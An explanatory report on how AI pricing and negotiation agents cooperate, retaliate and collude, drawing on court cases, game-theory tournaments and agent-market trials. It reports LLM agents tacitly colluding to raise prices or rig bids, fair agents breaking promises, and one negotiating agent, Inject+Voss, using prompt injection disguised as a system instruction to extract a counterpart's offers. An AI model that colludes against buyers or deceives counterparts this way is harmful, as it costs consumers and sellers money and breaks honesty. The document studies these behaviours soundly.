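No court has tested this theory in a criminal trial. The Justice Department had not yet brought a criminal case over an algorithmic pricing tool, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases*. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* mentions a 2015 prosecution that involved pricing algorithms, but the facts were quite different and the case ended in a plea deal.

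A civil judgment against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, bars it from using detailed real-time pricing data. In July 2026 a federal appeals court allowed guests of Atlantic City casino hotels to pursue a claim over shared software called Rainmaker. According to 何's *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (2026), the guests allege that the hotels gave it private data on prices and occupancy and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The court found the claim plausible but said that using an algorithm is not necessarily anticompetitive. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) describes a similar proposed class action against petrol station operators.

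The RealPage and casino cases rely on shared software or data as evidence of coordination. If the lamp shops buy agents from different developers, exchange no data and each learn that undercutting leads to retaliation, they may well not be breaking US law. A developer that sells both shops the same cooperative agent runs a greater legal risk. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning against adopting software on the understanding that competitors will use it too and that it will help stabilise prices.

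A shopkeeper may not know that their pricing agent is colluding. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, agents built on GPT-4 kept prices high, but when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. Glad says that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

Telling agents not to collude helps only somewhat. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the Fish experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor worked even better. Lee describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

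### When retaliation hits bystanders

Unlike the lamp buyers, some third parties lose when agents stop cooperating, so forgiveness helps them instead of hurting them. Suppose a potter depends on the loading dock hours that the furniture maker and the printer leave free, and each padded request takes away two of those hours. The printer's agent pads one request by mistake.

| Both agents play | Hours the potter loses |
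|---|---|
| Grim | 2 in the first week, then 4 every week |
| Tit for tat | 2 every week until the next error |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving one defection in three | 6 in total, on average |
| Contrite tit for tat | 4 in total |

The potter has done nothing wrong and can't end the feud. A developer who looked only at the two firms' payoffs would underestimate the damage from an unforgiving agent.

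In a market with more than two sellers, a price cut meant to punish one rival also hurts the others. If one of Lee's four sellers cuts its price to 1.50 while the rest charge the monopoly price, the profit of each of the other three falls from 0.20 to 0.08, though two of them may have done nothing to provoke the cut. Buyers, however, would welcome the lower price.

An agent can often choose a narrower form of retaliation. If a school's purchasing agent pays late, the caterer's agent could stop deliveries, but the pupils would go without lunch. It could instead charge interest or ask for payment in advance, which would affect the school's budget first. The pupils may still be affected eventually, but the school would have time to correct the problem before then.

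Harm to third parties deserves particular care if agents also punish counterparts for what they did to others, which the Cooperative AI Foundation calls third-party sanctioning. Such punishment can support a useful norm, but it also means bystanders may get hurt in more relationships, and an agent acting on someone else's report may punish the wrong party.

### When a counterpart's agent represents it badly

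The counterpart's principal is a party to the interaction, but it can end up in a third party's position if its agent serves it badly. For example, a print shop whose agent always cooperates with an extortionate agent may never have decided to accept that agent's terms.

Sellers in a cartel can also profit unequally without knowing why. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to start with the highest price and settle at the highest price. Their rivals charged a few cents less and sold more, so shops using Gemini earned less from collusion than shops using Claude or DeepSeek. A regulator that blamed the seller who raised the price would often blame the one that profited least of these three.

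The other side may also take advantage of an agent's weaknesses. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit biases in AI shopping agents. The shopper loses money to an arrangement that their own agent didn't detect.

A delegated agent can't be expected to look after both principals equally. In ordinary bargaining it can assume that the counterpart's agent is competent, and the printer can replace its agent if it isn't. That assumption fails when the counterpart's agent shows clear signs of malfunction. If the printer's agent suddenly gives up every Friday slot for nothing in return, the furniture maker's agent should ask for confirmation before relying on the offer. It is harder to protect users whose agents are merely weaker this way, because nothing looks wrong.

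### Asking who pays for the cooperation

A disposition such as tit for tat does not account for effects on outsiders. Two games can have identical payoffs for the players and opposite effects on everyone else. Before applying its disposition, the agent therefore needs to check whether cooperation would harm anyone outside the game.

To tell whether cooperation harms third parties, the agent can compare it with what would happen if both sides acted independently. Honest booking at the dock benefits both firms because it stops them wasting hours, and it also gives the potter more hours. Charging 8 for lamps avoids no waste, so the shops' extra 100 has to come from the buyers.

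Suppose the furniture maker and the printer both need cardboard boxes, and their agents combine the two orders into one. Two deliveries would cost the supplier 80 each, while a single large one costs 100. The supplier saves 60, gives the firms a discount of 40 and keeps 20. This cooperation leaves nobody worse off. But if the two firms are the supplier's only customers and their agents agree not to outbid each other, the price may fall even though the supplier saves nothing. The supplier is then worse off, as the lamp buyers were. The firms get a lower price in both cases, so the agent has to know where the discount comes from.

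Letting another agent into a queue makes the vehicles behind wait longer, though it can look as harmless as swapping places. Suppose two delivery firms' agents queue for a charging point every day, one in second place and the other in ninth. If they swap places and need equally long to charge, nobody else waits any longer. If the agent in second place instead lets the other in ahead of it, the other agent gains seven places, the agent that let it in loses one, and the six vehicles between them lose one each. The firms' combined gain of six places comes entirely from those six vehicles. If the agents reciprocate by taking turns to let each other in, each firm gains an average of three places a day.

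In a bidding ring, the buyers at an auction agree not to compete. Suppose two agents bid every week for a lot worth 100 to each of their principals. If they compete, the price rises to about 100. If they take turns bidding 60 while the other stays out, each principal gains an average of 20 a week and the seller loses 40. Fish and colleagues found a milder version of this without any agreement. They had two GPT-4 agents with equal valuations bid in repeated auctions where the winner paid its own bid. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often, and the extra profit came out of the auctioneer's revenue.

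Whether cooperation harms third parties depends on the baseline used for comparison. Lamp buyers can reasonably expect the price that competition would bring, but they can't complain when two shops that were mistakenly selling below cost stop doing so. Some useful cooperation also leaves an outsider slightly worse off. For example, a taxi driver who used to park in the dock when it was empty loses that space if agents agree to use those hours. A developer's rules on side effects should determine how large a loss should stop an agent from cooperating.

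Once an agent finds that cooperation would harm outsiders, as it does in price-setting between competitors, it should not use forgiveness or reciprocity. It should choose its best price given what its rival charges now, without rewarding restraint or punishing cuts. In the lamp market, this means charging 7 every week. The shop earns at least 150, which is 50 less than in a successful cartel, but it avoids the risk of charging 8, being undercut and earning nothing. This rule is stricter than what US law requires of a human shopkeeper, so the developer should tell users about it.

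Such a rule also needs checking against the prices agents charge. Keppo and colleagues found that two agents told to maximise profit over a short horizon charged competitive prices. But when Fish and colleagues only told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 they charged without that instruction. The agents' plans also mentioned price wars more often.

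## How language models play repeated dilemmas

Training gives a language model a disposition even if nobody has written one for it, by making some responses to a defection more likely than others. Researchers measure this disposition by giving the model the payoffs and the record of past moves, usually with an instruction to score as many points as possible, and counting how often it cooperates after each outcome. The results differ between models from different developers and between versions of the same model.

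### Seven evolutionary tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models made 31,949 decisions and wrote a short reason for each. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten classic strategies, including tit for tat, Grim and win-stay lose-shift. One of the ten, Bayesian, estimates which of four simple strategies its counterpart is playing and picks the best reply.

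Each tournament had five phases, and in each phase every player met every other. Between phases, the researchers multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded. After every round, a match continued with a fixed probability, which the models knew. This probability was 0.9 in four tournaments, 0.75 in two and 0.25 in one. The first two values are above both thresholds for stable cooperation, 1/2 and 2/3, and the last is below both.

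The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The final tournament added Claude 3 Haiku. It started with four copies each of the three models, the Bayesian player and a player that moved at random.

| Models | Chance of ending | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI cooperated | Final copies (Gemini, OpenAI) | Most common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
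| Older | 10% | 63% | 81% | 2, 2 | Win-stay lose-shift (6) |
| Older | 25% | 47% | 80% | 2, 2 | Tit for tat (3) |
| Newer | 10% | 85% | 88% | 2, 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer | 25% | 77% | 87% | 2, 2 | No change |
| Newer | 75% | 2% | 96% | 16, 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer, with a random player put back each phase | 10% | 84% | 87% | 3, 2 | Bayesian and generous tit for tat (4 each) |
| Newer, with Claude | 10% | 93% | 96% | 6, 3 | Gemini and Bayesian (6 each) |

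Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 96% of the time and went from four copies to five.

The models were competitive but seldom won. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so finishing with three copies instead of two means little. They also describe a 25% chance of ending as a sweet spot at which populations become stable, but rounding may explain much of that, because a strategy with two copies earned a third only if it scored about 12% above the average.

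The exception is the 75% tournament, where the difference was enormous. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected, which is the best policy in a game that short. GPT-4o mini kept opening with cooperation and died out after two phases, although it retaliated in five of the six cases where a match continued after a counterpart had exploited it. Their average scores, 2.17 a move for GPT-4o mini and 2.21 for Gemini, understate the difference because Gemini's average includes the later phases. By then Gemini had driven out the players it was exploiting, and nearly everyone left defected and earned about 1 a move.

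### How the models answer a defection

When the chance of the game ending was 25% or less, the newer models all cooperated at least 98% of the time after mutual cooperation. They differed in what they did after either player defected. The table shows their cooperation rates in the tournament with all three models. The last column is the product of two of these rates, which is the chance that two copies of a model would both cooperate in the round after one of them defected by accident.

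| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Two copies recover at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% | 1% |

None of these is tit for tat, which always cooperates after a round in which it defected and its counterpart cooperated (DC). Gemini was closer to Grim, because once it had started punishing a counterpart, it usually kept defecting even if the counterpart cooperated.

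These rates also indicate whether a counterpart would gain from an occasional betrayal. A counterpart that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in every round that the model punishes it. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, the expected loss is about 10 points against Gemini, 3.6 against GPT-4o mini and 1.5 against Claude, so only Claude is forgiving enough for the gain to exceed the loss. However, the calculation treats each model as a fixed set of four probabilities, and a model that can see up to 20 past moves might become less forgiving if a counterpart defects repeatedly.

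The models' forgiveness also depended on their opponents. Against mostly classic strategies, in matches with the same 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini forgave only 16% of unprovoked defections and Gemini 3%. When the researchers kept reintroducing a random player, the rates rose to 23% and 11%. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as adaptation to a noisy environment. But forgiving a random player is a mistake, because it cooperates half the time whatever the other player does. Defecting against it earns an average of 3 points a round, compared with 1.5 for cooperating.

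### What the written reasons add

Two other language models classified a random tenth of the reasons. Where they agreed, for both the OpenAI and the Gemini models, about three quarters of the reasons discussed the counterpart's likely behaviour. The possible length of the game came up in 95% of Gemini's reasons and 76% of OpenAI's, which fits with Gemini's much sharper response to the 75% chance of ending. In one reason from that tournament, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance and then concluded that cooperating "could foster trust".

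The models also retaliated more often when the reasons they gave discussed the counterpart. After a defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when their reason discussed the counterpart and never when it didn't, though there were only about 23 such cases. For Gemini the figures were 97% and 85%.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that a model's reasoning produces its move. Their best evidence is two moves that followed from mistakes in the reasoning. Gemini rarely cooperated when the match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, but it did so once after miscalculating the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33. An OpenAI model cooperated after writing that both sides had always done so, although its counterpart had just defected. These are single examples, and a model could also choose a move first and then write a reason to fit. A developer can use such reasons as clues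 to why an agent retaliated, but should judge its disposition by its moves.

### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

An earlier experiment, reported in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), found a much less forgiving model. It tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, all from 2023 or before. The games lasted ten rounds, the models knew the length, and the payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0. One partner was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

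GPT-4 played ten rounds against a partner that defected once and then always cooperated. It cooperated in the first round, when the partner defected, and never cooperated again. GPT-4 scored 90 points and its partner 10. If GPT-4 had forgiven the defection at once, it would have scored 72 and its partner 82. Refusing to forgive earned GPT-4 more points, but only because this partner never retaliated. Constant defection is also the equilibrium in a game with a known last round, so the experiment can't show that GPT-4 was vindictive. It does show that one defection was enough for GPT-4 to stop cooperating, and that it would exploit a partner that didn't retaliate. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds.

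Changing the order of the options, their labels or the cover story made little difference. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again, as people tend to. Telling an agent at the loading dock that booking requests occasionally fail might therefore work as well as explicitly instructing it to forgive.

Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 played the same way whatever the chance of another round, and didn't change its behaviour in the last round. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly responded to the chance of another round, so not all language models ignore the chance of future rounds.

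### Strategies written in advance

A model can also write a complete strategy before play begins, which is closer to choosing a disposition in the sense used here. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, asked GPT-4o for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, then had it turn them into code. The 75 programs played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds.

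The researchers repeated this with three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt described the game. In the second, GPT-4o also criticised and rewrote its own strategy. In the third, it planned for a realistic situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade rules, and then converted the plan into a strategy for the game. The table shows average points per round.

| Prompt | Two cooperative strategies | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Two aggressive strategies |
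|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.00 | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| With self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.20 |
| Realistic situation | 2.82 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 1.65 |

Neutral strategies did almost as well as cooperative ones, so GPT-4o leaned towards cooperation without being asked to. Aggressive strategies always outscored the cooperative strategies they met, yet a user who asked for aggression against a cooperative counterpart gave up between 0.4 and 0.9 points a round. The same gap between winning a match and earning points appeared throughout Axelrod's tournaments.

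With the plain prompt, aggression was still the best response to aggression (1.81 versus 1.55). This makes the choice of an agent's attitude a stag hunt, in which aggression would be the better choice only if more than about 78% of counterparts were aggressive. With the other two prompts, aggression was never the better choice, so a small change in how developers ask for a strategy could determine whether a market of aggressive agents persists.

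Willis and colleagues point out that this method lets a user read and test the strategy before the agent uses it. If the agent instead chooses each move as it plays, the user has no written strategy to check.

Populations of models can also change over generations without anyone retraining them. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents decide how much to give to changing partners whose recent behaviour they could see. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, where newcomers could learn from their strategies. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Only the Claude populations did better when agents could also pay to punish others. Results varied between runs of the same model, so a good result in one run is weak evidence of a good result in the next.

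### People playing against models

The most recent large model in any of these experiments is the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people each played seven repeated games, either with GPT-5.2 or with another person. After every round, there was an 80% chance that the game would continue. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, so cooperation can be stable if the chance of continuing is above 35%. These payoffs make cooperation easier than payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 would.

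| Partner | Chat | Person cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% | 69% |

A single conversation worked nearly as well as talking before every round, probably because GPT-5.2 gave people little to renegotiate. In every condition, it cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of games, and it seldom defected first. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in over 99% of cases without chat and in 82–95% with it.

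Without chat, GPT-5.2 nearly always retaliated after a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, while people punished for between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that its play in that condition was about 90% tit for tat. With these payoffs, a generous tit-for-tat player could forgive a little over half of all defections and still deter cheating, so GPT-5.2 was harsher than necessary. Still, about 40% of the people who couldn't chat with it seem to have defected constantly, and forgiving them would only have lost points.

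Earlier studies found that people cooperate less with machines than with people, which psychologists call the machine penalty. This penalty was not evident here once people could talk to the model. The comparison is imperfect because the sessions without chat and those between two people took place in Birmingham, and the others in Lancaster. Differences between the two groups of British students could explain part of the model's 8-point advantage over human partners, but are very unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of conversation.

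People may also have been less wary of GPT-5.2. With chat before every round, an estimated 40% of those paired with it cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of those paired with a person. The estimated share playing tit for tat was 40% with a person and zero with GPT-5.2. These estimates are uncertain because only about one round in six followed a defection, and unconditional cooperators and reciprocal players behave the same way until someone defects. If the estimates are roughly right, a friendly agent that talks well could defect a good deal without retaliation.

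*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that people respond better to fair agents than to altruistic ones. The study recruited 1,152 students in China and gave GPT-4 agents one of three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help its human partner, the selfish one cared only about its own score, and the fair one balanced its own interest with the common interest, giving slightly more weight to its own. Each student played ten rounds, exchanging messages with a new partner in each.

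Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other students. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and even less with selfish agents, by about one standard deviation. The cooperative agents kept every promise, and many students took advantage of this. The fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, mostly to avoid the risk of exploitation or an unequal result.

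Wang and colleagues' results don't show that an agent should sometimes break promises. The study compared whole personas, so it can't separate the effect of the broken promises from everything else a fair agent said and did. Partners also changed every round, so students didn't have to fear retaliation from an agent they had just exploited, which left an always-cooperative agent vulnerable. GPT-5.2 met the same people repeatedly and punished them for defecting, which gave them a reason to cooperate that the students lacked.

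### Models and learning programs are different players

Older evidence about algorithms in repeated games comes mostly from programs that learn by trial and error, and it transfers poorly to language models. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper from Düsseldorf, compared pairs of people with pairs of Q-learning programs, the type that also learned to keep prices high. It tested twelve combinations of continuation probability and reward for cooperating. When the programs used standard settings, people cooperated more in all twelve, significantly so in eight. In one combination where cooperation could be an equilibrium, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the programs less than 1%. Programs that experimented much more during training did slightly better than people, but only when the continuation probability and the reward were both high.

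The programs also cooperated in ways people rarely do. Many learned win-stay lose-shift. Others cooperated only after mutual defection, so two of them playing each other alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Grim was rare when the same two programs trained together throughout, but it became common when Kasberger and colleagues kept changing the partners.

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2023, two GPT-3.5 agents played the same game. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the agents cooperated at high rates, mostly unconditionally or by tit for tat, and hardly responded to the continuation probability or the reward. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about cooperation, while a Q-learning program has to learn to cooperate by playing. This probably explains why the language model cooperates more at the start and why it can fail to adjust when the incentives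 change.

### What carries over to a working agent

Niceness is the most consistent result. GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 all generally opened by cooperating and continued to cooperate with a cooperative partner. Singh and colleagues also describe the models in their tournament against classical strategies as nice, provocable and generous, but their comparison with people had only ten participants and is inconsistent about whether the models or the people adapted faster. Forgiveness rates varied far more, from zero in GPT-4's ten-round games to 63% for Claude 3 Haiku. A developer can therefore expect most models to cooperate at first, but has to check how they behave after the first defection.

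The wording of a prompt can override either trait. The models that Pal and colleagues tested abandoned cooperation when told to exploit the other agent. The language of the prompt may also matter. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Proverbio and others in which the same models tended to cooperate more in English than in Arabic or Mandarin. It also cites 2026 work by Sakai and others in which prompting for an agreeable personality led GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cooperate.

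Such prompts have little effect on some models, however. In their own experiment, Leon and colleagues gave four small open models 20 characters, from a trusting student to a vengeful young man, and had them play 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, with conversation before each choice. Both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 cooperated throughout most games regardless of character, while the two Gemma models varied much more. Asking for a tough agent may therefore work with some models and not others.

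The models may behave this way because they recognise the game, as they often do. Gemini named tit for tat in one of its explanations and wrote that it had proved highly effective. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that other models, presumably trained on the same literature, played differently, and that Gemini adjusted to the length of the game. This is good evidence against simple recitation, but it doesn't show how the models would play a dilemma they didn't recognise. In the available tests, disguising the game changed little. GPT-4 was just as unforgiving when Akata and colleagues presented the game as a cooking competition, and GPT-4o's cooperative strategies still earned 2.82 a round with each other when it had planned for a realistic situation. But both disguises kept two clearly marked options and known payoffs, whereas an agent at the loading dock sees requests, logs and excuses, and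 first has to decide whether anyone has defected.

Results also change from one model version to the next. Cooperation rose from 63% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 85% with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the tournaments with a 10% chance of ending, and from 47% to 77% in those with a 25% chance. Every large model in these experiments, including GPT-5.2, has since been replaced by a newer one, so designers should run new tests before relying on any of the percentages.

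Such a test needs more trials than researchers often run. For example, Llama 3.3's forgiveness rate of 26% came from only 50 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%, which could be above or below the one-third limit for generous tit for tat. A developer would need about 140 trials with the same forgiveness rate to be reasonably sure that the model was under the limit, and would have to repeat them for each new version and each substantial change to the agent's instructions.

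## Tough and cooperative agents in markets and negotiations

People who ask an agent to buy or sell something for them are more likely to write "drive a hard bargain" or "be nice" than to specify a forgiveness rate. The agent then haggles in ordinary language, where no move is labeled as cooperation or defection. Several recent experiments have tested such agents in markets and negotiations. In most of them, tough instructions helped the user slightly or not at all, and the choice of model mattered more.

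### A market for colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the trial in which agents traded on behalf of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 people in the San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, they listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

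Anthropic ran three more markets in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person was randomly assigned either Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, with equal odds. Participants chose how aggressive their agents should be, so aggressiveness was not randomized. One asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge which instructions were aggressive.

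The table compares the two influences. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of the stronger model | Effect of aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher (p = 0.057) | 5.2 points higher (p = 0.43) |
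| Price when selling | $2.68 higher (p = 0.03) | About $1 higher (p = 0.28) |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower (p = 0.015) | $0.56 higher (p = 0.78) |

Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but only about $1 of that difference remained once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' asking prices. In their interviews, aggressive sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher on average.

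Tough instructions may still help, despite these results. Based on the p-value, the plausible effect on what aggressive buyers paid ranges from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, which includes savings larger than those from the stronger model. The estimate is imprecise because each person's instructions stayed the same in all four markets, so Anthropic could only compare people who gave aggressive instructions with other people. A similar study would need roughly five times as many participants to have a good chance of detecting a $2.45 saving. A better design would assign the instructions at random and change them between markets. Anthropic also notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect their agents' performance.

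### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, had agents trade books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to a trading floor to swap the book for one they would like more. Each person also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could score how well the agent had represented them. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

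According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, agents told to be tough and merciless did slightly better for their principals. Some of the more cooperative agents made concessions, such as accepting a book that their principal had ranked lower, so that everyone would get one.

Whether such a concession is a mistake depends on whether the people will trade again. Suppose Ana's agent can get her either a novel, worth 3 points to her, or a cookbook, worth 2. Ben values the novel at 3 and the cookbook at nothing, because he already owns it. If Ana's agent takes the novel, she gets 3 and Ben gets 0. If it takes the cookbook, she gets 2 and he gets 3. In a single swap, taking the cookbook loses Ana a point, so her agent should have her permission. But if they trade every month and are equally likely to be in either position, each person averages 2.5 points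 per trade when both agents make this concession and 1.5 when neither does. A one-day book swap measures the points people lose when their agents concede, but not the points they would gain from other agents' concessions in later trades.

A tough agent also needs to know what its principal wants. After the five-minute conversation, an agent's ranking of two books matched its principal's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good given how short the conversation was, but an agent that knows this little will sometimes fight hard for the wrong book. The company concluded that the markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their principals, and less because of how they traded. Telling an agent more about a user's tastes may therefore help more than telling it to be ruthless.

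### Warmth and dominance in 180,000 negotiations

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) copied Axelrod's method in the largest study of negotiating agents, *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They invited people to write instructions for an agent and had every agent negotiate with every other. The version later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000 negotiations. An earlier version, with 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations, describes the method and results in detail.

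All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so they differed only in their instructions. They negotiated a chair sale, a lease between a landlord and a tenant, and a job offer. Price was the only issue in the chair sale, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who cares most about rent might accept a longer lease in return for lower rent if the landlord cares most about the lease's length. Agents could always walk away.

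The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant being assertive and competitive. An agent can be high on both or low on both.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | No significant difference |
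| Own gain when there was a deal | Lower | Higher |
| Own gain in the lease and job negotiations, including failures | Higher | No significant difference |
| Joint gain when there was a deal | No significant difference | Lower |
| Counterpart's rating of the experience | Higher | No significant difference |

Vaccaro and colleagues report that warm agents got worse terms but reached more deals. When there were several issues to settle, the extra deals outweighed the worse terms. In the negotiation over a chair, warm agents reached more deals and got better ratings, but gained no more value overall. A user who only wants a low price on one item therefore can't infer from this study that a warm agent will get it.

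Two of the entries show how far an agent's manner can differ from its aims. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose instructions called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it claimed little value. Therapist 2.0 was instructed to prioritize building rapport, then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible. It reached deals, earned a good share of their value and left its counterparts satisfied.

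Vaccaro compares the success of warm agents to that of nice programs in Axelrod's tournaments. The parallel is weaker than it seems, because Axelrod used "nice" to describe a program's moves, not its tone. Therapist 2.0 had a friendly tone but was instructed to take as much as it could. Extortionate and reciprocal agents could each be charming or curt.

The study also can't establish that warmth caused the better results. Participants wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote warm ones may have been better at designing agents in other ways. The statistical model controlled for dominance but not for other traits, such as how thoroughly an agent prepared. Preparation helped the overall winner, NegoMate, which analysed its aims and set a walk-away price before each negotiation. It reached a deal 81% of the time, one of the highest rates in the competition, and ranked in the 93rd percentile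 for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction.

Another agent, Inject+Voss, claimed more value than any other by cheating. It used prompt injection, sending its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked for the counterpart's opening, middle and final offers and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Inject+Voss's counterparts rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition. The agents had no memory of earlier dealings with each other, so Inject+Voss never lost a later sale because of the trick. A purchasing department that fell for it once could warn its agent before the next negotiation, or stop buying from the seller. An honesty rule would forbid the tactic in any case.

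### Stronger and weaker agents

The gap between models in Project Deal was large compared with the prices. The median item sold for $12, and the stronger model got its user a price about $2.50 better on each deal, whether buying or selling, or about $14 per person over five or six deals. People with the stronger model also completed about two more deals. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the average price effects may be somewhat overestimated, because stronger agents may also have found better opportunities.

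The participants seem not to have noticed. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 participants who were represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's set of deals and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

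In repeated dealings, a reciprocal agent can retaliate only against a betrayal it detects. The students who resisted extortion in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues could see they were getting less because they knew the game's payoffs. But a seller who accepts $38 for a bike doesn't see that another agent would have got $65. A strong agent might therefore keep the larger share for years without provoking any response, and neither tit for tat nor reviews from satisfied customers would protect against this.

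Other studies mostly agree that weaker agents cost their principals money. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research in which sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally matched agents. In one negotiation, a buyer's agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone, which was below the usual $1,000 but well above the buyer's $500 budget. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models in supply-chain negotiations realised more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off.

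*LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators and found that the models made offers near the extremes of the possible range, whatever their bargaining power, while people adjusted to the situation. Stronger models didn't negotiate better by its measures, but these cover only the timing and rigidity of concessions, so stronger models could still earn more in other settings. The results do suggest that a model can be firm by default, without assessing whether firmness will work.

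Some of these weaknesses are probably smaller in newer models. *PieArena* (2026) used business-school cases in more than 25,000 negotiations between agents and 167 sessions between people, and found that the best agents negotiated about as well as MBA students. In December 2026, Yale University announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Yale promised some of the clearest answers yet about which model does best and why, but its announcement did not name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

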